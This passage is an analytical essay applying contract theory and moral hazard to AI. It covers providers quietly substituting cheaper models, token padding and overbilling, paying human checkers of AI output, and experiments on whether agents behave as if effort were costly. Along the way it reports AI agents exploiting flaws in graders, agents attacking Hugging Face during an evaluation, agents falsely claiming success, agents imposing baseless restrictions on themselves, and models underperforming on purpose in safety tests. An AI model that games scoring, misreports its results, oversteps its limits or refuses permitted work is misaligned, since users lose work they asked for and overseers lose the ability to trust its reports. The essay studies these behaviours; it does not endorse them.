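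"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" builds on an idea that economists took from legal scholars, that law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in their path even if the contract never mentions it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. The paper conjectures that any robust solution to AI alignment must let AI systems draw on norms from outside the reward. Language models start with some advantage over that robot because they learn from text in which people object to broken vases, but they may know a norm and still not follow it.

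*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) accepts the comparison and extends it to social norms. Wang and colleagues describe their model as conceptually related to contract design, although they do not explicitly use that field's tools. In the model, a designer chooses the reward and the language model responds to it under a KL penalty. If the reward has an upper limit, the best reward scheme gives the full amount to every response above a certain quality and nothing to the rest. A designer should therefore exaggerate the user's preferences to overcome the base model's habits. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen agree that AI agents lack built-in common sense, but still recommend treating them as if they maximised payment minus cost. They base this partly on treating the agent and its provider as one, but the assumption of maximising payment minus cost suits a company better than a model.

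### Agents that serve the score

Evidence from recent models fits the view that a reward can distort behavior even when effort has no cost. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, compares two related DeepSeek models on a benchmark of tool use. The original model exploited flaws in the scoring 0.6% of the time, and a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. This suggests that training on a reward taught the model to exploit the scoring, although the comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report rates from zero to 22.3% among 13 leading models tested with automatic graders of tool use. The zero doesn't contradict Wang and Huang's theorem, because a model that never exploits a grader may still neglect what the grader misses, but it does show that an imperfect score doesn't always lead to blatant cheating.

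In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found how much such behaviour can affect a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The same runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

Pursuing a high score doesn't necessarily mean doing less work. METR's August 2026 investigation describes how OpenAI's agents did a great deal of work that nobody had asked for when they attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

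## Where effort cost remains: the companies that run AI and the people who check it

An AI model may be indifferent to how much computation it uses, but the company that runs it pays for chips and electricity. If a customer hires that company and can't see how it produced the work, the hidden-action model applies in its original form. The company is the agent, computation is its effort, and the cost of effort is the money it spends on computation. People who check AI output also have the ordinary human cost of effort.

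Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, count computation as a cost to an AI agent. They suggest that moral hazard could arise even if a provider had only trained its agent to maximise the company's profit. But the agent doesn't have to share the provider's interests for this to happen, because the provider can cap the number of tokens or send a request to a cheaper model whatever the agent prefers.

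### Tokens as effort

*Contracting for LLM Delegation*, by Sreenivas and Larson, works out what a customer should pay when the provider privately decides how many tokens to spend. If the provider spends x tokens, the model's accuracy is

M(1 − e^(−kx))

If the provider uses x tokens, the model's accuracy is M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k sets how quickly it gets there. Each further token adds less accuracy than the one before. Each token costs the provider c, in units where a point of accuracy is worth 1 to the customer. The customer pays the provider an incentive share α of the value produced, so the provider chooses x to maximise αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx.

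The first token is worth αMk to the provider and costs c. The provider therefore does nothing unless α exceeds the threshold τ = c/(M·k). Above it, the provider keeps adding tokens until the next one no longer pays for itself, which gives an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α). The customer keeps the rest of the value:

(1 − α) · M(1 − τ/α)

The customer's payoff is highest at α = √τ, where it equals M(1 − √τ)². The table shows three cases, with all columns after the first two given as percentages of M.

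| Threshold τ | Best share √τ | Accuracy | Customer's payoff | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 7.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% | 81% | 6.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 0.9% |

If computation becomes a hundred times cheaper, the best share falls to a tenth of what it was. As computation gets cheaper, the share tends to zero because accuracy has a ceiling, as in the earlier linear contract with a limit on useful effort. The provider's profit is a limited-liability rent, because the customer can't charge the provider a fee for the right to do the job. Sreenivas and Larson show that this profit happens to equal the agency cost, which is 19% of the first-best surplus in the top row and 0.9% in the bottom row.

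Limited liability is a less natural assumption for a large AI company than for an employee without savings, because the company could afford to pay refunds or penalties for bad work. It could even rent the business from the customer, like the risk-neutral repairman, and would then choose the efficient number of tokens.

### A cheap model or a strong one

A provider with two models also chooses which to run. At a low incentive share it prefers the cheap one. If the strong model is worth its cost at all, there is a share above which the provider switches to it. (If the strong model has the lower τ, the provider uses it at every share.)

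To get realistic curves, Sreenivas and Larson ran six small open-weight models on 2,962 mathematics problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, all with known answers. They recorded how many questions each model answered correctly within each token budget. The formula fitted well once they allowed for an initial stretch of tokens that yields no correct answers.

Their figures for two Llama models on MATH show how much the customer loses when the provider's choice of model is hidden. The smaller model has an accuracy ceiling of 50% and costs 0.005 per token, while the larger has a ceiling of 82% and costs 0.02. A customer who could insist on the larger model would offer a share of 0.227 and keep 49.0 per question, counting each percentage point of accuracy as 1. But at that share the provider makes 7.4 from the smaller model and 4.6 from the larger, so it runs the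 smaller one. To make the provider switch, the customer has to raise the share to 0.367. The customer then keeps 44.6, which is still more than the 37.2 it could keep at best with the smaller model.

At the switch, accuracy rises from 47% to 70%, while the token budget falls from about 700 to 590. A customer who judged effort by counting tokens would conclude that the provider had started shirking.

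Sreenivas and Larson then let a learning algorithm play the provider, choosing a model and a budget by trial and error. Its switching points came within about 16% of the predicted ones on both sets of questions:

| Pair of models | Questions | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | MATH | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | MATH | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Llama 1B and 3B | MMLU-Pro | 0.59 | 0.63 |
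| Gemma E2B and E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The experiment supports the accuracy curves more than the prediction about companies. The researchers programmed the algorithm to maximise profit, and they mostly set the strong model's price in the range where a switch would occur. The experiment doesn't measure how often real prices fall in that range.

### What payment per token rewards

Most customers don't pay by results. A subscription works like a flat wage, so the provider profits from every token it saves. When customers pay per token instead, the provider earns more from a longer answer, as long as the price of a token exceeds its cost. Zhang and colleagues point out that padding would be harder to notice in AI agents than in chatbots, because much of an agent's work, such as changes to background files, is invisible to the client.

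Suppose a provider charges 10 cents per thousand tokens, and generating them costs it 6 cents with its strong model or 2 cents with a cheap one. A customer asks for an answer from the strong model, and the answer takes a thousand tokens.

| What the provider does | Profit (cents) | Profit if computation were free |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as asked | 4 | 10 |
| Pads the answer to 1,500 tokens | 6 | 15 |
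| Uses the cheap model instead | 8 | 10 |
| Answers as asked but bills for 1,500 tokens | 9 | 15 |

Of the three abuses, only substituting a cheaper model is shirking in the defined sense, and only it stops being profitable when computation is free. Padding and overbilling become more profitable. Both arise because the customer pays for a quantity that the provider controls and the customer can't easily check, so cheaper chips won't remove them. A provider can overbill when the customer never sees some of the tokens, such as a model's hidden reasoning, and has to trust the provider's count.

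### Paying for measured quality

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, propose that customers pay according to an automatic score instead. The score can come from running tests if the output is code, or from another language model if it is conversation.

The customer's problem is then a statistical one. Suppose the customer pays a sum B whenever an answer passes some test. The test wrongly fails the strong model with probability FN and wrongly passes the cheap one with probability FP. Using the strong model raises the provider's chance of payment from FP to 1 − FN. If it also costs b more, the customer must pay at least

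B = b/(1 − FN − FP)

If the strong model passes 80% of the time and the cheap one 40%, B is 2.5 times b. This is the limited-liability bonus from the two-action example, with the difference in computing cost replacing the agent's cost of effort. Saig and colleagues prove that the contract with the smallest maximum payment always has this form and uses the test with the smallest total error. This holds even if the provider has many models and the customer knows only an upper limit on the difference in cost.

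They calculated contracts for three sizes of Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, assuming the customer wants the largest. On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the provider's exact costs raised the necessary payment by about 15%. The payment was higher for the easier set because the models' pass rates were closer together there, so a pass was weaker evidence of which model had written the code. On a set of 80 conversation prompts scored from 1 to 10, one of the best contracts paid nothing for the worst answers, a base amount for most, and extra for the highest scores.

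These calculations assume that the customer knows how often each model gets each score, and they use rough cost estimates based on electricity use. The score also has to measure what the customer wants. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, paying by score encourages padding again.

Scoring also has a cost. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, a fixed cost of verification does not change the best share, but the customer should not offer a contract if that cost exceeds M(1 − √τ)². Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study contracts that let the customer start with a cheap evaluation and buy a more accurate one only if needed.

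### Customers who can leave

Pay for performance can fail when the customer may cancel at any moment. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies this setting with a provider that silently routes requests to a cheaper model.

Suppose the customer pays a fixed sum per successful task and leaves after the first success. The provider then gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it picks the model that costs less per success. In coding data that Velasevic and colleagues use, Claude Opus 4.1 solves 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves 50%, but Opus costs 3.4 times as much to run. A success from Opus costs the provider about 2.75 times as much, so the provider earns more with Sonnet however large the payment is. The harm to the customer may be small, because the customer still gets a success, after an average of 2.0 attempts instead of 1.6.

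Another scheme pays the provider a large sum only if every task succeeds. This is the cheapest way to induce quality over a fixed number of tasks. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider is never paid and might as well run the cheap model from the start.

Velasevic and colleagues propose a single payment when the customer leaves, made only if the results up to then are at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one. For Opus and Sonnet, this means paying if at least about 56% of the tasks succeeded. They prove that no contract that works for every possible exit rule has a smaller maximum payment. If the customer leaves after one task, an honest provider running Opus still gets nothing 39% of the time, because Opus fails the task that often. A more lenient threshold reduces the risk of an honest provider going unpaid but requires a larger payment.

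The proposal assumes that customers have enough bargaining power to dictate such terms, or can band together to get it. There is also little evidence yet about how often providers cheat. Velasevic and colleagues say that drops in the quality of AI services are well documented, and that it is "not hard to believe" a strategic provider would exploit customers' inability to tell why. But a drop in quality does not show a motive, and a provider caught substituting models could lose far more in future business than it saved. Velasevic and colleagues cite Cai and colleagues, who audit whether a service runs the model it advertises, and Velasco and colleagues, who study the incentives in billing by the token.

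### The human checker's bonus

Cheaper computation makes a provider less tempted to substitute a weaker model, but it doesn't reduce the effort of reading the output. Better models also make the people who check that output harder to motivate.

Suppose an AI system is right with probability q. A human checker can catch every error, at an effort cost of c per case, or approve the output unread. The employer can't see which the checker does, but eventually learns whether the result was correct, and pays a bonus B if it was. Checking gives the checker B − c, and approving unread gives qB. The checker does the work only if

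B ≥ c/(1 − q)

The bonus is 5c at q = 0.8 and 100c at q = 0.99. The checker collects the bonus every time for work that costs c, so the rent at q = 0.99 is 99c per case. This is the limited-liability rent again, for the case where a shirker succeeds 99% of the time.

If an error costs the employer L, checking is efficient when (1 − q)L is at least c. But the employer will pay for it only when (1 − q)L is at least c/(1 − q).

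| AI accuracy q | Bonus needed | Checking is efficient if an error costs at least | Employer pays for checking if an error costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5c | 5c | 25c |
| 0.99 | 100c | 100c | 10,000c |
| 0.999 | 1,000c | 1,000c | 1,000,000c |

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, a rational organisation may respond by delaying advanced AI, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

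The last response follows from the formula, though it sounds perverse. Suppose an error costs the employer 1,000c. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the employer won't pay 100c per case for checking, and so loses an average of 10c per case to errors. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the employer pays the checker 5c per case and has no errors. The worse system is therefore cheaper to use. The best arrangement would be the better system with a checker, at a cost of c per case, but that would only be possible if the employer could see the checking.

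A checker with a good outside option needs a smaller premium, because the ordinary wage for the job may already exceed the bonus. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) includes this in a model of work done with AI. In the model, high effort always produces a good result, and low effort produces one with probability q. Unless the worker could get more elsewhere, the employer must pay (c_H − c_L)/(1 − q) for a good result, where c_H and c_L are the costs of high and low effort.

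They assume that AI makes all work easier, but barely acceptable work more so, which widens the gap between c_H and c_L. For example, suppose a good result is worth 28, q is 0.5, and the worker has no other offer. AI lowers c_H from 10 to 9 and c_L from 4 to 1.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay needed for high effort | 12 | 16 |
| Profit from high effort | 16 | 12 |
| Profit from low effort | 10 | 13 |
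| Worker's gain under the firm's choice | 2 | 0 |

The firm switches to a low-effort job. Its profit falls from 16 to 13 and the worker loses a rent of 2, even though AI has reduced the cost of every kind of effort. The firm would be better off without the technology, but it may be unable to keep it out. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of firms bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at more than 90% of the firms used personal AI tools for work. The result depends on how AI is assumed to change c_H and c_L. If AI helped careful workers more than careless ones, the gap between the two costs would shrink, and so would the pay needed to motivate careful work.

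### Making checking cheaper

The bonus is proportional to c, so a tool that halves the effort of checking halves the bonus. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier. But halving the AI's error rate doubles the bonus, so to keep the bonus constant, checking would have to become easier as fast as the AI becomes more reliable.

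It helps more if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time overall, and all its errors fall in a recognisable 5% of cases, where it is right only 80% of the time. The employer needs a checker for those cases alone, at a bonus of 5c each. The bonus averages 0.25c per case over all cases, compared with 100c if the same errors could turn up anywhere. Wharton's summary of the paradox likewise favours predictable strengths and weaknesses over uniform reliability.

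Employers can also reduce the bonus needed per case by tying one bonus to many cases. Suppose a checker handles 100 cases from a system that is right 99% of the time, and gets a bonus only if all 100 results are correct. A checker who approves everything unread has a 37% chance of getting it. The bonus must be about 158c to make checking every case worthwhile, and at that level checking only some is no better. That is about 1.58c per case, compared with 100c if each case had its own bonus. This assumes that checking never misses an error and that the employer finds out whether every result was right. A checker who sometimes misses an error despite working hard would risk losing the whole bonus.

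### Planted errors

In March 2026, Yin, Su and Li argued in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that paying for accuracy is the wrong approach. They proved that when payments rise linearly with the number of correct results, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − q). More complicated payment rules can slow this growth, but they proved that the payment to a risk-neutral checker must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/(1 − q).

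The theorem assumes a fixed number of tasks. If the employer can enlarge the batch as errors become rarer, the payment per case need not grow. With 1,000 cases and an accuracy of 99.9%, for example, the all-correct bonus again comes to 1.58c per case. But few employers can wait for a thousand verified results before paying anyone.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in the AI's output. With probability ρ, the employer replaces the output with an answer it knows is wrong, and it pays a bonus b if the checker supplies the right one. A checker who can't tell planted errors from ordinary output has to examine every case to earn the bonuses. Checking is worthwhile if ρ·b is at least c, the checker's cost of effort per case. If 5% of cases have planted errors, the bonus must be at least 20c, so the employer pays at least c per case on average, however accurate the AI is.

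The expected bonus then equals the checker's cost of effort, so the checker earns no rent. A checker who approves a planted error unread is always wrong, so shirking never earns the bonus. Labelling companies have long used ordinary test questions with known answers, but a worker can get those right by copying the AI whenever the AI is right.

The scheme requires several things of the employer:

- It must control what the AI shows the checker, or else find enough real cases that the AI gets wrong.
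- It must know the right answer to each planted case, and pay to prepare it.
- It must make planted errors look like the AI's real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers slightly, or reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected.

The last requirement seems the hardest to meet. If a glance catches the planted errors but not the real ones, the checker will only glance at the work. The employer would then have the same problem as the school that pays its teacher by test scores. Reusing real mistakes as planted errors reduces this risk, but a new version of the AI may make different kinds of mistakes.

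Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on data collection, where an employer hires people to label some cases and uses the labels to estimate a statistic such as an average. They combined planted errors with a rule that sends people the cases the AI is least sure of. For the same precision, their method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on a survey of American voters, and about 70% less on a set of protein data. No human checkers took part. The researchers assumed that a checker who makes an effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, catches a fraction e of errors at an effort cost of e²/2, and that everyone responds to the bonus as the model predicts, so the savings show what the scheme would achieve under those assumptions.

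## Do AI agents behave as if work were costly?

The planted-error study simulated checkers who find effort costly, which is a fair assumption about people. Researchers often assume the same of AI agents. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat computation as costly to the agent. Su's *Incentive-Responsive Agents* lets an AI agent choose a hidden effort level e between 0 and 1 at a cost of ½·c·e².

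Su then simulates such an agent. With a fixed prompt and no bonus, its average effort is close to zero, because the program makes effort costly. With verified bonuses, audits, promotions and resources matched to each task, its average effort is 0.56, but here the program also gives the agent a liking for effort, which would produce an effort of 0.3 without any bonus. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether a real language model behaves as if effort were costly.

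### What would count as evidence

A cost of effort is a preference over actions, so we can look for one by watching what an agent chooses. Suppose an AI agent can review a contract by reading either the summary or all 80 pages. It gets the same score either way, though its user would prefer the full reading. An agent that regularly reads only the summary behaves as if effort were costly, and the hidden-action model applies to it.

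An experimenter can measure the agent's cost of effort by raising the score for the full reading until the agent switches to it. If that takes 3 extra points, the cost of the extra effort equals the value the agent places on 3 points. An agent with no cost of effort would switch for any increase in score.

The model also predicts that the agent would work less on flat pay than with a bonus, and more when someone checks its work and pays accordingly. It would cut more corners on longer tasks if the reward didn't grow with their length, because there would be more effort to save.

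Each of these patterns can have other causes. The agent may be unable to do the task. The provider may cut off its output. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention users who complain that usage limits waste their tokens on responses that never finish. Training may have taught the model to stop early, for example by penalizing length or computation. Or the model may do badly on purpose, perhaps to hide some of its ability in a safety test.

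| Why the agent does less | With a bonus it values | With a higher output limit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort is costly to it | More work | No change |
| It can't do the task | No improvement | No improvement |
| The provider cuts off its output | No change | More work |
| Training taught it to stop early | Little change | No change |
| It wants a bad result | More work only if the bonus outweighs that aim | No change |

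Learned early stopping is hard to tell apart from a cost of effort, because both lead a model to do less work when short and full answers pay the same. Raising the reward for a full answer can separate the two. If the model then writes one, an effort cost describes it well. If it still stops early however large the reward, its behaviour is closer to a habit, and no contract would change it.

A bonus can test whether an agent finds work costly only if the agent values the bonus. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen write that AI agents' responsiveness to incentives is "less clear" than people's and depends on training. An experimenter can check whether an agent values the bonus by offering it for one of two options that take equal work. If the agent ignores the bonus there too, its response to a bonus for extra work is not evidence about the cost of effort.

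### A game with a stated cost

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, by Dane Malenfant, measures when AI agents stop giving up points to help another agent. In the basic game, two agents each pick from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Each agent can find out only the other's unsafe option. It first chooses between answering an easy question of its own for 0.35 points and spending k points to look up the other agent's unsafe option and then post a warning. The team earns a reward only if both agents end up with the best safe option.

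To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the second agent with a script. Looking up the unsafe option then always brought the team reward, and answering the easy question never did. The tested agent received a share α of a team reward worth 1 point. Looking up the option therefore earned it α − k, against 0.35 for the easy question, so the lookup paid only if the share was above

α* = 0.35 + k

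At a cost of 0.20, for example, the boundary is a share of 0.55. Malenfant tried nine costs from 0 to 0.40 and collected 3,015 decisions from each model. For three models, the share at which they looked up the option half the time was close to the prediction, with an average error of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Two others, Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5, looked it up more than half the time at every cost and share, so they had no switching point to measure.

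| Share of decisions to look up the option | Lookup loses 0.05 | Both pay the same | Lookup gains 0.05 | All cases where it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

The cost in this experiment was a number in the prompt, which listed the points each action would earn. The models could nearly always identify which action earned more points. The lookup was a short command, hardly more work than answering the easy question. Sol and Nemotron therefore followed a payoff that Malenfant had assigned, as any program that maximises a stated number would, so their behaviour is not evidence that they dislike work.

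The experiment limits how strong any such dislike could be, at least for this one small action. A model that disliked the lookup itself would choose it only when the gain exceeded the stated cost by enough to make up for that dislike. Sol, Opus and Nemotron all chose the lookup at least 99.8% of the time when the gain exceeded the stated cost by 0.05 points, so any dislike must be worth less than 0.05 points to them.

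The errors of 0.013 to 0.030 mostly reflect how the models break ties. Apart from the boundary itself, the nearest shares Malenfant tested were 0.05 either side of it, and the switching point comes from a line drawn between the results at neighboring shares. Sol chose the lookup 0% of the time at the share just below the boundary and 68.9% of the time on it, so its line crosses 50% about 0.014 below the boundary. Nemotron rarely chose the lookup at a tie, so its line crosses 50% about 0.024 above.

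These ties also test the tie-breaking assumption. A principal who cared about the team would want the lookup, which Opus and Fable always chose at a tie and Nemotron almost never did. The assumption would therefore describe Opus and Fable well but not Nemotron. Nemotron's choice would be equally consistent with a very small cost of effort and with a preference for answering a question whose answer it already had.

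Opus and Fable also helped when helping lost them points, in 46.3% and 97.9% of such cases, which is the opposite of shirking. In its printed explanations, Fable usually acknowledged the loss and put safety first, as in "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Opus helped in only 14.8% of cases when the loss was 0.05 points, below its overall rate for losing cases, so it helped more often when the loss was larger. Neither a fixed cost of effort nor a fixed private benefit from helping produces that pattern. Malenfant suggests that Opus puts safety first more often when the conflict is larger, but notes that printed explanations don't establish what caused a choice.

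### The same models without a script

Malenfant also ran the full game, with the same model playing both agents. Most models again did less as the stated cost rose. Sol chose the lookup 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 4.4% at 0.40. Opus chose it 100% of the time at zero cost and 13.3% at 0.40.

Fable behaved very differently than it had with the script. It chose the lookup only 55.6% of the time when it was free, 5.6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Its reluctance to use a free lookup may not reflect a dislike of work, because even a free lookup meant giving up the 0.35 points from the easy question, and the team reward of 0.5 points per agent came only if the other agent also did its part. By my arithmetic, a free lookup is worth choosing only if the other agent is at least 70% likely to do so, and Fable may have doubted that. It also often failed to answer in the required format,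 in about half of cases at a cost of 0.10. Whatever the reason, a model that nearly always helps in one version of a game and rarely helps in another doesn't have a single cost of effort that can be applied to a new task.

Larger groups produced something like the free-riding in Holmström's team model. At a cost of 0.10, Opus chose the lookup 90% of the time in a group of two and 14.7% in a group of ten. The stated payoffs can also explain this drop. In a group of ten, the reward depends on nine other agents. If each is 90% reliable, all nine do their part 39% of the time, so the lookup brings 0.19 points on average and costs 0.45, counting the easy question. Sol still chose the lookup 96% of the time in groups of ten, so a larger group doesn't lead every model to free-ride.

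### Promised bonuses and extra resources

Su tested real language models as well as the simulated agent. The experiment used 60 tasks of four kinds: finding a free slot in several calendars, filtering tables, answering questions from documents, and planning jobs that depend on one another. A program checked every answer. Su ran each task with every combination of neutral or persuasive wording and a basic or enriched setup, for a total of 240 runs. The persuasive prompt told the model that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success".

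| | Neutral wording | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Basic setup: all tasks solved | 90% | 87% |
| Basic setup: calendar tasks solved | 60% | 53% |
| Basic setup: tokens per task | 823 | 879 |
| Enriched setup: all tasks solved | 100% | 100% |
| Enriched setup: tokens per task | 1,103 | 1,062 |

The wording had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 62% of the time). But the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement, because the model failed only six tasks with neutral wording, all of them among the 15 calendar tasks. Su compared results task by task, and by that method, fixing five of the six failures would give a p-value of about 0.06, and fixing all six would give about 0.03. The persuasive wording would therefore have needed to produce a perfect score to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

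Token use measures effort more directly than success does. The persuasive prompt raised token use by 7% in the basic setup and lowered it by 4% in the enriched one, so there is no consistent sign of extra work here either.

If a larger experiment confirmed that such wording has no effect, the models might have no cost of effort and already be doing all they can. Or they might have a cost of effort and not value the promised bonus. Su acknowledges that "we cannot pay a language model", and a worker who doesn't believe he will get a bonus, or has no use for one, will ignore the offer whether he is lazy or diligent.

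*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It scores models on a scale from 0, for a model that maximises its stated payoff whatever its instructions, to 1, for a model that follows instructions whatever the payoff. Seven of the 12 models tested scored near 1. Models of similar size and ability scored quite differently, which suggests that the score depends on how developers trained the model to treat instructions. If a model follows instructions whatever the payoff, raising the payoff is a poor test of whether it dislikes the work. In Malenfant's game, by contrast, the prompt made the payoff the agent's objective, and some models followed it closely.

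The enriched setup did make a difference, raising success on the calendar tasks from 60% to 100%. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.008 for this, but that figure belongs to the comparison under persuasive wording. Under neutral wording it is 0.032. The setup changed several things at once:

- It sent the more valuable tasks, including all the calendar ones, to a stronger model.
- It raised the limit on reasoning from 1,200 tokens to 3,000 for those tasks.
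- It checked every answer and allowed a second attempt, with feedback, after a failure.

A worker who does better when given a more able colleague, more time and a second try may not have been shirking before. To test for shirking, an experimenter would keep the model and its limits the same and vary only whether the agent expected its work to be checked.

Su's theory also assumes that an agent claims success whenever nobody checks, since it loses nothing by lying. The AI models tested falsely claimed success about once in 240 runs. The tasks were short, as Su notes, so agents that control their own reports over a longer period might behave differently.

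### Unfinished work in long tasks

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy and gave them outlines when they asked for finished work. Developers have long since replaced those models, but current agents still leave work unfinished and do worse on longer tasks, as a cost of effort would predict.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that performance falls sharply as tasks need more steps that depend on one another. It also criticizes most evaluations for giving only an overall success rate, which reveals little about why an agent failed. The cause matters here because small errors can produce the same decline without any reluctance to work. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

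*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 attempts at tasks of different lengths and found that success rates fit a rule in which an agent has the same chance of getting each step right. Larger models were more reliable, but even the strongest stayed well below perfect. On a task that required tools, every model's success rate fell from near perfect to near zero within 16 steps. The constant reliability per step counts against the idea that agents slack off more as a task goes on, because their reliability would then fall from step to step. It doesn't rule out shirking, because an agent that skipped each step with the same small probability would produce the same curve as one that made mistakes at that rate.

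To tell shirking from inability, researchers have to look at what the agent did. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) does this for editing. The models fully or partly carried out 93.8% of the instructions. Outright failures to comply, such as an empty response, made up 3.0% of steps, and 1.7% for the ten best models. When a document was badly damaged, it was usually because the model had attempted the edit and got it wrong. This fits inability much better than shirking. Some of the partly completed edits could be shirking, though. They made up 9.5% of steps where the document stayed intact and about 20% of steps where it was moderately or badly damaged.

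An assistant that handles someone's affairs over several days has more chances to neglect them. *OptionWorld* (2026) simulates such work, including insurance and housing problems, and leaves agents to discover what needs doing from daily events and records. In one case, an insurer reports an unpaid premium although the bank has issued a receipt. The three most common problems were that agents skipped follow-ups and retries they could have made, failed to find or connect the relevant facts, and imposed restrictions on themselves that had no basis in the task.

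The effects of help suggest that agents leave easy follow-ups unsent for reasons other than laziness. Supplying the missing facts turned some failures into successes, and a reminder could get an agent to resume an action, though often too late to finish the rest of the task. Such help would give an agent that had lost track of the task a new reason to act. It would not give a shirker one, because it neither makes work less burdensome nor increases the agent's reward, unless the shirker took the reminder as a sign that someone was watching.

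*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of the parts a user asked for appear in the answer. If a prompt asks for eight items and the model supplies five, that counts as a failure to comply. This method is good at finding incomplete answers, but the reward for a complete answer never changes, so it can't show whether the model would have written the other three items for a larger reward.

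Some agents also do more work than they should. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a documented case of AI agents that kept talking to one another indefinitely, and they recommend safeguards against overspending. Agents that treated their own computation as a significant cost would presumably have stopped.

### Reasoning that shortens on harder problems

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a pattern that fits a cost of effort better. It tested three models that write out their reasoning before answering (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini) on puzzles of increasing difficulty. In most of the experiments, the reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got harder, up to a point that differed between models. Beyond that point it got shorter, even though the models were well below their output limit.

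An agent with a cost of effort would behave similarly. Suppose solving a puzzle is worth 10 to the agent, and every thousand tokens of reasoning has an effort cost of 1. The agent will use 2,000 tokens to solve an easy puzzle and 8,000 to solve a harder one, but it will give up at once on a puzzle that needs 12,000, because the effort cost would exceed the value of the solution.

However, a model with no cost of effort could also stop early on a puzzle it has no chance of solving, because further reasoning would gain it nothing. In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025), the length of reasoning peaked at a problem size of about 100, and no model solved a larger puzzle. To reveal a cost of effort, an experiment would need to show a model stopping early on puzzles it could solve by reasoning for longer.

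Training may explain the shorter reasoning too. If a model fails a type of puzzle on every attempt during training, the reward is always the same, so the model learns nothing about how long to reason on such puzzles. How long it does reason on them then depends on what it learned from easier ones.

The output limit could also matter even if the model never reaches it. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time, takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs and 32,767 with fifteen. A model that has learned not to start answers that won't fit might stop well short of the limit.

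The length of reasoning also depends on the effort setting. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* compared o3-mini's low, medium and high settings and found that the model solved larger puzzles on high, but also used more tokens on small ones it could already solve. If o3-mini is described as having a cost of effort, the person who chooses the setting can change that cost. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for current ones.

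### Settings and training that look like laziness

An agent can seem lazier to users who don't know that its settings have changed. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent six weeks complaining that its quality had dropped. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company found three unrelated causes in the product and none in the underlying model. One was that on March 4 it had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the interface appeared to freeze while the model was thinking.

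On April 16, Anthropic also added an instruction to make the agent less wordy. Combined with other changes to the prompt, it made the agent's code worse, and the company withdrew it four days later. A user who noticed the agent doing less was therefore seeing the effects of the company's decisions. The company gave speed and wordiness as its reasons, not the price of computation. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

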